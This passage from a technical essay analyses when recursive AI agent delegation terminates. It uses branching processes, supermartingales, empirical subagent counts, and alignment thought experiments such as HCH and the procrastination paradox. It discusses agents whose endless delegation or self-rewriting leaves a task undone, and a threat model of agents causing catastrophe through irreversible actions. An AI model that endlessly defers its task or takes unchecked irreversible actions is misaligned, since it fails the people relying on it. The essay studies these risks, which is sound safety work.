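where $e_t$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of draft $t$. The value is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. The loop stops early if $d_t$ is below 0.06 twice in a row, and otherwise after six rounds.

In a test on 60 questions that require several linked facts, the changes became smaller on average. But they shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs, so the rule stops after two small changes instead of one. Early stopping used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds and gave almost the same average quality.

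Waiting for the drafts to settle did not appear to improve them. Stopping after the first draft used 86% fewer tokens than running six rounds and scored slightly higher, though the difference in score could be due to chance. Choosing the best-scoring draft from each run would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gain is probably illusory, because the same small language model wrote and scored the drafts, and the highest of several unreliable scores tends to be too high by chance.

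Stopping when several agents agree has a similar weakness. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that a majority can reach the same wrong answer by coincidence, and that agents may abandon an agreement as they reason further. A limit on rounds ends the discussion in either case, but sometimes just before the agents would have corrected a mistake.

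## Random spawning and termination with probability one

Language models usually stop delegating even when nothing forces them to, so a system without hard limits may still terminate in practice. Probability theory can show to what extent this tendency guarantees termination.

Suppose each agent independently starts a random number of children, with the same probability $p_k$ of starting $k$ children. Let $m$ be the average number of children per agent. This is the Galton–Watson branching process, which grew out of Francis Galton's Victorian study of how surnames die out. A surname passes from father to sons much as delegation passes from a parent agent to its subagents.

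### The extinction equation

Let $q$ be the probability that the delegation tree is finite. If the root has $k$ children, the tree is finite exactly when the trees below all $k$ children are finite. Each child is in the same position as the root, so this has probability $q^k$. Averaging over the possible values of $k$ gives

$$q = f(q), \qquad \text{where } f(s) = p_0 + p_1 s + p_2 s^2 + \dots$$

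The number 1 always solves this equation, and $q$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. To see why, let $q_n$ be the probability that the tree has no agent at depth $n$. Then $q_0 = 0$, because the root exists, and $q_{n+1} = f(q_n)$. These probabilities rise towards $q$. If $s$ is any solution between 0 and 1, then $q_0 \le s$, so $q_1 = f(q_0) \le f(s) = s$. Repeating this step gives $q_n \le s$ at every depth, so $q \le s$.

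For example, suppose each agent starts two children with probability 0.6 and otherwise none, so that $m = 1.2$. The equation is

$$q = 0.4 + 0.6\,q^2,$$

and its solutions are 2/3 and 1. The tree is therefore finite with probability 2/3 and endless with probability 1/3.

If $m$ is at most 1, there is normally no solution below 1. For any $s$ from 0 up to but not including 1, $1 - s^k$ is at most $k(1 - s)$, so

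$$1 - f(s) = \sum_k p_k (1 - s^k) \le m(1 - s) \le 1 - s.$$

Therefore $f(s)$ is at least $s$. For $s < 1$, the two are equal only if every agent starts exactly one child, because $1 - s^k$ is strictly less than $k(1-s)$ when $k$ is 2 or more. In every other case with $m \le 1$, the only solution of $f(s) = s$ is $s = 1$, so the tree is finite with probability one.

*Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), a review of models of reproducing populations, states this theorem and excludes as trivial the case where every individual has exactly one child. For agents, that case is a real hazard, because each agent passes its whole task to one subagent and the chain never ends.

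### The average size of the tree

The average number of agents at depth $n$ is $m^n$. If $m$ is less than 1, the average size of the whole tree is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - m},$$

which is 10 agents for $m = 0.9$ and 100 for $m = 0.99$. Near 1, a small error in estimating $m$ therefore makes a large difference to the expected bill.

The number of agents in a single run can be far from the average, as *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* points out. If each agent starts two children with probability 0.45 and otherwise none, runs average 10 agents. Yet 55% of runs consist of only the root agent, and about 2% have more than 100 agents.

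At $m = 1$, every term of the sum is 1, so the average size is infinite even though the tree is finite with probability one. Suppose each agent starts two children with probability 1/2 and otherwise none. Half of all runs have a single agent, but about 1 in 40 has more than 1,000 agents and about 1 in 1,250 has more than a million. The average number of agents per run never settles as more runs are included, because rare, enormous trees keep pushing it up.

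*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* applies the branching process to the safety of agents authorized to take irreversible actions, such as deploying code. Suppose each agent independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. For $m = 0.9$, the chance that any agent in the tree causes one is about 1 in 100,000. For $m = 1$, if each agent spawns either two children or none, the chance rises to about 1 in 700. If $m$ is greater than 1, the chance is at least the probability that the tree is endless, however small each agent's own chance is.

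### Certain and almost-sure termination

A system terminates almost surely if it ends with probability one. This is weaker than certain termination, which means that no endless run is possible. For example, if each agent randomly starts either two subagents or none, every agent could happen to start two, however unlikely that is, and the run would never end. If the mean number of subagents each agent starts, $m$, is at most 1, these endless runs have total probability zero, so the system terminates almost surely but not certainly.

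If the average number of agents in a run is finite, the run terminates with probability one, but the average can be infinite even when every run ends. Suppose a root agent starts one subagent for each row of a file, and users supply a file of $2^k$ rows with probability $1/2^k$, for $k$ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the subagents don't delegate, every run ends. But each possible file size adds $2^k \times 1/2^k = 1$ to the average number of subagents, so that average is infinite.

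| System | Every run ends | Probability of ending | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 children per agent, depth limit of 3 | Yes | 1 | At most 8,421 |
| One subagent per row of the file above | Yes | 1 | Infinite |
| Two children with probability 0.45, otherwise none | No | 1 | 10 |
| Two children with probability 0.5, otherwise none | No | 1 | Infinite |
| Two children with probability 0.6, otherwise none | No | 2/3 | Infinite |

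Only the first row gives a limit on the bill for a single run. Someone who pays for thousands of similar runs can also use the third row to budget, but not the second or fourth.

### A rank that falls on average

An ordinary ranking function has to fall at every step, but for a random process it can be enough for the rank to fall on average. A ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative rank that, until the process stops, falls at each step by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ in expectation, given everything that has happened so far. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) credits the use of this method to Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan in 2013 and to Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns in 2015.

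If such a rank starts at $Y_0$ and the process takes $T$ steps, then $T$ is finite with probability one and

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{Y_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the expected number of steps. *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states this theorem in a more general form. The proof is short. Each step lowers the expected rank by at least $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the process is still running before that step. The sum of those probabilities over all steps is $\mathbb{E}[T]$. Since the rank can't go below zero, the total fall $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[T]$ can't exceed $Y_0$.

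To apply this to delegation, let the rank be the number of tasks that no agent has yet taken up, as in Smullyan's ball game. The rank starts at 1, and at each step an agent takes up one task and may add new ones. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next agent adds at most $m$ tasks on average, with $m$ less than 1. Then the rank falls by at least $1 - m$ per step on average, so the expected total number of agents is at most $1/(1 - m)$. This is the same figure as before, but the proof no longer requires agents to act independently.

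The method can't prove termination at $m = 1$, because the theorem would imply a finite average number of steps, and the average is infinite. If each task spawns either two children or none, the number of outstanding tasks goes up or down by one with equal probability, which is the classic random walk. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* gives a more general rule that covers this case. Under this rule, a program terminates with probability one if, for example, the rank never rises on average and always has at least a 50% chance of falling by at least 1. The number of outstanding tasks meets both conditions, so it reaches zero with probability one.

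*Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (2017) extends the method to several numbers compared in lexicographic order. For probabilistic programs that use only linear arithmetic, software can find such ranks in polynomial time.

### Several types of agent

Real systems often use several types of agent. Suppose a planner always starts three coders, and each coder starts a new planner with probability 0.2 and otherwise starts nothing. Each planner has three children but leads to only $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ new planners on average, so the tree is finite with probability one.

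A ranking supermartingale bounds the average number of agents in a run. In this case it is a total that counts 10 for each waiting planner and 3 for each waiting coder. When a planner starts, the total loses 10 and gains 9. When a coder starts, it loses 3 and gains $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ on average. The total therefore falls by 1 on average each time an agent starts, so a run that begins with one planner has at most 10 agents on average.

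If coders start a planner with probability 0.4 instead, each planner leads to 1.2 new planners on average. There is now one extinction equation for each type:

$$q_P = q_C^3, \qquad q_C = 0.6 + 0.4\,q_P.$$

*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that the extinction probabilities are the least solution of such a system. Here $q_P$ is about 0.56, so a run that starts with a planner has about a 44% chance of never terminating.

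Branching processes leave out the effect of a child's answer on its parent. For example, a planner might start a second coder only if the first one fails. Recursive Markov chains, which Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis analysed in a 2009 article, can model this dependence. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In a recursive version, chains can call one another like procedures in a program. The planner's chain can pause while a coder's chain runs, then continue from a state that depends on how the coder's chain ended.

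According to *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013), if no type can call itself, even indirectly, the system unfolds into an ordinary Markov chain, which may be exponentially larger. Delegation then has a depth limit, because no type can occur twice in a chain of agents. If types can call themselves, the analysis still requires a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A language model's choices depend on the text it receives, so any such list is an approximation.

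### How many subagents agents start

The amount of delegation varies with the task. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks with delegation turned on. The average number of subagents per run was 6.69 on easy tasks, 7.53 on medium ones and 15.84 on hard ones. On the hard tasks from LoopsBench, a benchmark of long development projects, Claude Code averaged 133.69 subagents per run. LoopsBench tasks made up 14.6% of the hard tasks but accounted for 62.9% of the subagents started on them.

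Those tests ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and the ultracode setting on. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where the prompts neither required nor prohibited delegation, Opus 5 never delegated, while Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs. An estimate of $m$ for one model, task and configuration may therefore be useless for another.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 7,244 production sessions of Claude Code and Codex. Only 7.8% of them started a subagent. When an agent started subagents in a turn, it started 1.49 on average, and no subagent started another. Product limits may explain the lack of nesting as much as the models' choices do. Either way, roots and subagents had different distributions of children in these sessions, whereas the simple branching model assumes they have the same one.

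Figures from *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, also conflict with the assumption that all agents have the same distribution of children. Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. If 4.9 is the average total per run, the average tree has 5.9 agents, which under this assumption implies an $m$ of about 0.83. The probability of starting at least one child can't exceed the average number of children, so at most 83% of roots could delegate, which is less than the 89% reported. If 4.9 counts only the root's own children, $m$ would be 4.9, and some runs would never end without a limit.

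Predicting termination requires the average number of children per agent at each depth, which none of these figures gives. *Quine* (2026), which runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, describes one exploratory run in enough detail to calculate it, though one run is too little evidence for a general estimate. A root agent that had to search 1,000 files in 8 turns started 10 children, and these started 25 more in total. The averages were therefore 10 at the root, 2.5 at depth 1 and 0 at depth 2.

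### Why finished runs are misleading

The 36 agents in the Quine run averaged 35/36, or about 0.97, children each. In any finite tree, every agent except the root is some agent's child, so a tree of $N$ agents always averages $(N - 1)/N$ children per agent. The average across agents from finished runs is therefore always below 1, even if other runs never end, so the Quine figure is not evidence that delegation tends to die out.

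The system that starts two children with probability 0.6 shows how misleading this can be. If $n$ agents in a finite tree have two children, $n + 1$ have none. The probability of any such tree is

$$0.6^n \times 0.4^{n+1} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \left(0.4^n \times 0.6^{n+1}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of the same tree in a system where each agent starts two children with probability 0.4. Finished runs of the two systems therefore have the same distribution of trees, with an average of five agents, even though the 0.4 system ends with probability one and the other runs forever a third of the time.

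A better estimate is the average number of children started by all the agents at one depth, across all runs. The sample has to include runs that the harness cut off, and the harness must cut them off late enough for the agents at that depth to have finished delegating.

### Averages that change with depth

If agents at depth $d$ start $m_d$ children on average, the average size of the tree is

$$1 + m_0 + m_0 m_1 + m_0 m_1 m_2 + \dots$$

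The expected total number of agents can be finite even if the root starts 100 children on average. It is enough that the average number of children per agent is finite at every depth and, from some depth on, stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

Delegation can continue forever with positive probability even if every agent starts fewer than one child on average. Suppose an agent at depth $d$ starts one child with probability $1 - 1/(d+2)^2$ and otherwise starts none. From depth 0, the probabilities are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product approaches 1/2, so the chain has a 1/2 probability of never ending.

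Agents may delegate less at greater depth. *Recursive Agent Optimization* treats the tasks at each depth as a separate distribution and notes that subtasks are often simpler or more structured than the original task. But this depends on how the agents divide the work.

### Copies of one language model

The assumption that agents choose independently is also doubtful. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which "a single set of weights drives every node". Two copies can still produce different outputs, because models usually pick their words partly at random. But if a certain kind of prompt leads the model to delegate, every copy that receives such a prompt will tend to delegate.

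Suppose a model delegates the whole task to one subagent for 30% of users' tasks and does the others itself. Suppose too that random sampling is off, so the same prompt always produces the same choice. Each subagent receives the same prompt as its parent and makes the same choice, so 30% of runs are endless. The average root starts 0.3 children. If agents were independent, the average run would have about 1.4 agents, and endless chains would have probability zero.

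The supermartingale argument doesn't apply here because its condition fails. A root whose task is unknown has 0.3 expected children, but a subagent has 1, because only tasks that the model passes on produce subagents. Measuring only roots would not reveal this difference.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* assumes independence only in a "stylized" analysis and gives a similar example for safety. If all agents share a defect with probability $\gamma$, and that defect always causes a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is at least $\gamma$, however reliable the agents are otherwise.

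Dependence between agents' choices can also make termination more likely. Suppose all agents at the same depth make the same choice: with probability 0.6 they each start two children, and otherwise they start none. Each level then has a 40% chance of being the last, so the tree is finite with probability one. If the agents chose independently with the same probabilities, a third of runs would never end. The average tree size is infinite in both cases.

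A harness could avoid relying on the model's behaviour by supplying the randomness itself. Suppose it lets each agent request at most five subagents over its whole run, and approves each request with probability 0.15, using its own random numbers. Each agent then has at most 0.75 children on average, whatever the models do and however similar their choices are, so the expected size of the tree is at most $1/(1 - 0.75) = 4$ agents. But the harness would refuse 85% of requests regardless of their merit, and a rare run could still be very large. With a fixed budget for the whole tree, the harness would limit every run and refuse no requests until the budget ran out.

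## Endless delegation in alignment theory

Two thought experiments from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, deliberately omit the hard limits that prevent endless delegation. In one, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom has the same help. In the other, an agent passes its goal to a successor, which can pass it to another. Since delegation can't end because money runs out in either case, it matters whether endless delegation can produce an answer or complete a task.

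### Humans consulting HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a hypothetical person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. Paul Christiano calls this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He proposed it in 2016 as the best way he knew to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

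Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a city should build a bridge. He asks the machine how much traffic the bridge would carry and what it would cost, and the copies of Hugh who answer ask questions of their own. Hugh and his copies form a delegation tree, which the definition doesn't require to be finite.

Let $H(q, M)$ be Hugh's answer to question $q$ when he has machine $M$. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

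$$M(q) = H(q, M)$$

for every question $q$. Because $M$ appears on both sides, this is a condition that a machine may or may not meet, and it doesn't by itself give a way to calculate the answers. If every chain of copies ends with someone who asks nothing, the answers follow one by one from the bottom of the tree upwards. Otherwise, there may be no solution or several.

The machine's answer has to match Hugh's, which is impossible if someone asks Hugh, "Will the machine answer 'no' to this question?" and he checks by asking the machine the same question. If it answers "no", he answers "yes", and if it answers "yes", he answers "no".

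The condition has many solutions if Hugh just repeats the machine's answer. If he is asked for the population of ancient Rome, he asks the machine, which gives the answer of a copy of him who has also asked the machine. The condition becomes $M(q) = M(q)$, which any number satisfies. In a comment on Christiano's post, the user cousin_it objects that HCH probably has many solutions and that some might be weird. For example, if some message is so persuasive that Hugh repeats it in answer to any question, a machine that always returns that message meets the definition.

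Letting the machine answer at random solves only the first problem. If it answers "yes" with probability $p$, the contrary Hugh answers "yes" with probability $1 - p$, and the two probabilities match when $p = 1/2$. More generally, if there are finitely many possible questions and answers, and Hugh can ask only a limited number of questions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution. There can still be more than one, and for the question about the population of Rome, any probabilities are a solution.

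Christiano also defines a version that someone could build, which replaces the perfect machine with a program that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same program. If the program always produces an output, every question gets an answer, but the prediction can be wrong. The contrary Hugh refutes any definite answer the program gives, and the trusting Hugh confirms it. Christiano notes that such a system can't be more capable than its prediction program, and he leaves open whether it would still reflect the person's judgement.

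### Limiting the copies

A depth limit makes the definition sound. Let $H_0$ be Hugh without a machine, and let each further level consult the one below:

$$H_{n+1}(q) = H(q, H_n).$$

If each copy finishes its own work, this gives exactly one answer at each level, because the level number is a natural number that decreases with each delegation.

Raising the limit doesn't necessarily improve the answers. If $H_0$ answers "yes" to the self-referential question, then $H_1$ answers "no", $H_2$ answers "yes", and the answers keep alternating. Every level answers the question about Rome's population with the guess that $H_0$ made without help.

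A conserved budget also works if every copy uses at least one unit of it.

Christiano's "strong HCH" lets Hugh hold longer exchanges with a copy of himself and share references to copies with other copies. The same copy can then work more than once, so the budget has to limit messages as well as copies.

HCH was attractive partly because Hugh consulted his equals. Under either kind of limit he no longer does, because each copy has less help than the one that asked it. The limits also restrict, to different degrees, which problems the copies can solve.

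Hugh can be replaced with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the original question. If the depth limit and the length of every message are limited in the same way, the resulting trees can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The copies can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because one computer could work through the tree a branch at a time, storing only the current chain of copies. They can solve everything in PSPACE because they can solve one of its hardest problems, evaluating statements such as "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that...", where each variable is 0 or 1. A copy takes the first variable and asks two other copies whether the rest of the statement is true, one with the variable set to 0 and the other with it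 set to 1. Those copies do the same with the next variable. For "every", both answers must be "true"; for "there is", one is enough. With 50 variables, the tree has $2^{51} - 1$ copies, more than two quadrillion.

A conserved budget of polynomial size allows only polynomially many copies, and a single program could do all their work in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. A depth limit therefore probably keeps more of HCH's power than a budget does, but only if there is enough compute to run an enormous tree.

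The hope behind HCH is that many people who each work briefly on a small part of a problem can match one person who thinks about it for a very long time, but it is also uncertain whether people can do this. Alignment researchers call this way of working factored cognition, and the research organisation Ought set out to test it.

Some tasks are hard to divide. Suppose the copies have to find a contradiction in a novel of 30 chapters, and each copy has time to read two. Checking every pair of chapters takes 435 copies. If finding the contradiction requires comparing three chapters, no copy can see it directly, and the copies have to pass on summaries that may leave out the relevant detail. A limit on the tree guarantees an answer here, but its quality depends on how well the problem divides.

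### The procrastination paradox

In the second thought experiment, an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about it in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), also from MIRI, gives a version with an exact description of the agent.

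Their agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof, takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. This component can therefore be unreliable without doing harm, as long as everything the agent's axioms prove is true. The agent's possible actions include changing its own code and leaving it unchanged for the next step.

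For the button, the default is to press it now. The alternative is to wait, which leaves the same agent in the same position one step later. The argument for waiting goes as follows:

1. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is just as good.
2. If it has such a proof, waiting again really is just as good, so the button will still get pressed.
3. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent may wait now.

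The agent waits. Its code and situation are the same at every later step, so it keeps waiting and never presses the button. The result is the same as when each agent passes on its whole task, except that here every agent in the chain has an argument that the task will get done.

### Löb's theorem

The mistake is in the second step of the argument, which moves from "the successor has a proof" to "what it has proved is true". Fallenstein and Soares show that the same move is necessary for justifying ordinary changes of code. To approve a successor, an agent has to establish that

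$$V(\text{successor's choices}) \;\ge\; V(\text{successor's default}) \;\ge\; V(\text{own default}),$$

where $V$ is expected value. The second inequality concerns the environment, and the agent may be able to check it directly. The first holds because the successor departs from its default only if it has a proof that doing so is no worse, but this helps only if the agent trusts such proofs.

Let $T$ be the agent's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of proof, and let $T'$ be its successor's. The agent trusts its successor if, for every statement $\varphi$, $T$ can prove

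$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,$$

which means "if $T'$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". An agent that keeps its own theory when it changes its code needs this with $T' = T$.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, makes that impossible for any useful theory. It says that if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

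1. Add "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ as an axiom, and call the result $S$. Since $T$ proves that a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true, $S$ proves that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$.
2. This amounts to a proof that $S$ is consistent, because if "$\varphi$ is false" led to a contradiction in $T$, that would be a proof of $\varphi$.
3. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Assuming that $\varphi$ is false therefore does lead to a contradiction, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

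If a theory proves, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable in the theory, then the theory proves every statement, including $0 = 1$. An agent using this theory could find a proof in favour of any action.

The theory $T$ contradicts itself if it trusts its own proofs of just one statement, that the button will get pressed. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves this statement, and the agent finds the proof and waits. But $T$ can also prove what the agent's code does, and since every later step is the same, it can prove that no one ever presses the button.

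### An agent that can't approve its own copy

An agent that reasons with ordinary axioms presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares consider ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. ZFC can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, so the argument for waiting fails at its second step and the agent falls back on its default.

The same caution prevents the agent from making obviously safe changes. It can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons with ZFC, even one that differs from it only in some harmless detail. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A remedy has to let an agent trust its successors without letting it procrastinate.

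The obstacle also affects an older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove that a new version is reliable if that version uses the same theory.

The machine also can't prove that any rewrite is better than staying as it is. It can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and if it is, the machine might accept any plan, including, by luck, the best possible one.

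### Trust that runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a simple remedy in which each successor gets a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then trust a successor that uses $T_6$, which can trust one that uses $T_5$, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares explain that all these theories are consistent if one assumes ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

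The agent can still put off pressing the button at most seven times. The agent that uses $T_0$ can't justify delegating the job, so it presses the button itself. The theory's number works like the counter in a depth limit.

After seven rewrites, the agent can't use this argument to justify another, however useful the change would be. Fallenstein and Soares call the remedy unsatisfactory for this reason. Starting at $T_{1000}$ only postpones the problem.

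Ordinals extend the method a little. Let $T_\omega$ contain the axioms of every $T_n$. An agent that uses $T_\omega$ can trust a successor that uses any particular $T_n$, and can choose $n$ when it needs to. The number of rewrites is then finite but has no fixed limit.

### Trust without end

A rank that falls with each rewrite eventually reaches the bottom, so an agent can keep rewriting itself forever only if trust runs in the other direction, with $T_0$ trusting $T_1$, $T_1$ trusting $T_2$ and so on. No theory in this sequence trusts itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly.

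The procrastination paradox does apply if each theory trusts the next on every statement. Suppose agent $i$ uses the theory $T_i$ and presses the button unless it finds a proof that a later agent will. $T_i$ can prove that agent $i + 1$ will either press the button or have a proof in $T_{i+1}$ that a later agent will. Since $T_i$ trusts $T_{i+1}$, it proves that the button gets pressed after step $i$. Every agent finds such a proof and waits, so the button is never pressed and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

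Each theory in an endless sequence can trust the next if that trust covers fewer statements. Fallenstein and Soares report such a sequence, found by Fallenstein in 2013, in which every theory proves only true statements. Each theory trusts the next about claims of the form "for every time $t$, this holds", where a program can check the claim for any given $t$. For example, "this" could be that the AI has not destroyed the world by time $t$.

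"Someone will press the button at some time" doesn't have this form, because no check at a particular time can rule out a later press. The agents' trust therefore doesn't extend to this claim, so they can't use it to justify waiting. But a program can check the claim "Someone will press the button by step 100", and agents could safely pass this task along until step 100, when one of them would have to act.

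Agents can use the restricted kind of trust to maximise value if later rewards count for less. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight of a reward at time $t$, with a finite total over all times. Let $u_t$ be the reward from the proposed action and $v_t$ the reward from the default, both between 0 and 1. The proposed action is at least as good if, for all times $m$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma_t u_t + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{k} \gamma_t v_t.$$

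The left side assumes the highest possible reward after time $m$, and the right side assumes no reward after time $k$. If the weights, their total and the rewards are all computable fractions, a program can check each case, so the whole claim has the form that trust covers.

Suppose the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the moment someone presses the button. Pressing it now is worth 2, and waiting one step is worth at most 1. The inequality fails for $m = 0$ and $k = 1$ because it would require 1 to be at least 1.5. A theory that proves only true statements therefore can't justify waiting.

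The drawback is that the agent has to care less about the distant future. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a finite time and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts forever. With weights like these the answer must be yes, and not everyone will accept that.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

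Real agents seldom prove anything about their successors, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust*. But Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, which researchers call tiling. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

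Avoiding the Löbian obstacle isn't enough to avoid the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares mention that the paradox returns in almost the same form in a probabilistic logic that Christiano and others meant to get around the obstacle.

The Alignment Forum post shows the same for reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program can consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random, much as a random answer gives the contrary Hugh a solution.

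Let $b_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ or a later agent presses the button. Agent $i$ must press it if $b_{i+1}$ is less than 1, and may do as it likes otherwise. If $b_i$ were less than 1, then $b_{i+1}$ would be too, because it covers fewer agents. Agent $i$ would then have to press the button, which would make $b_i$ equal to 1. So $b_i$ must be 1 for every agent.

Each agent is therefore certain that the button will be pressed, and none has to press it. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to the button being pressed at some point and probability 0 to each agent pressing it. The agents get their certainty from one another, just as each copy of Hugh gets its answer about Rome from the next copy.

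The certainty would disappear if the button had even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each step. Then $b_{i+1}$ would be less than 1, and every agent would have to press the button immediately.

### Whether the infinite case matters

Some participants in the forum discussion doubt that the paradox needs solving. One points out that it arises only if the relation between agents and successors isn't well-founded. The agents' argument has a step from each agent to the next but no base case. In a finite universe, or if the first agent builds in a suitable rank, some agent eventually presses the button. Another participant finds the paradox hard to take seriously because they think infinite situations are very unlikely and failures in them are very common.

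One reply is that people see at once that someone has to press the button now. A theory of reasoning that misses this hasn't captured how people reason about infinite situations, so it gives less reason to be confident in an AI built on it. One participant attributes this reply to Soares's work on Vingean reflection, which studies how an agent can reason about successors more intelligent than itself.

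The objection is right that a finite chain can't procrastinate forever, but a limit on delegation doesn't guarantee that the button gets pressed. If a harness allows five delegations, the button gets pressed only if the last agent does the job itself when it can't delegate further. An earlier agent has good reason to rely on the chain only if it can account for the limit and show that the last agent will have the tools and budget to act.
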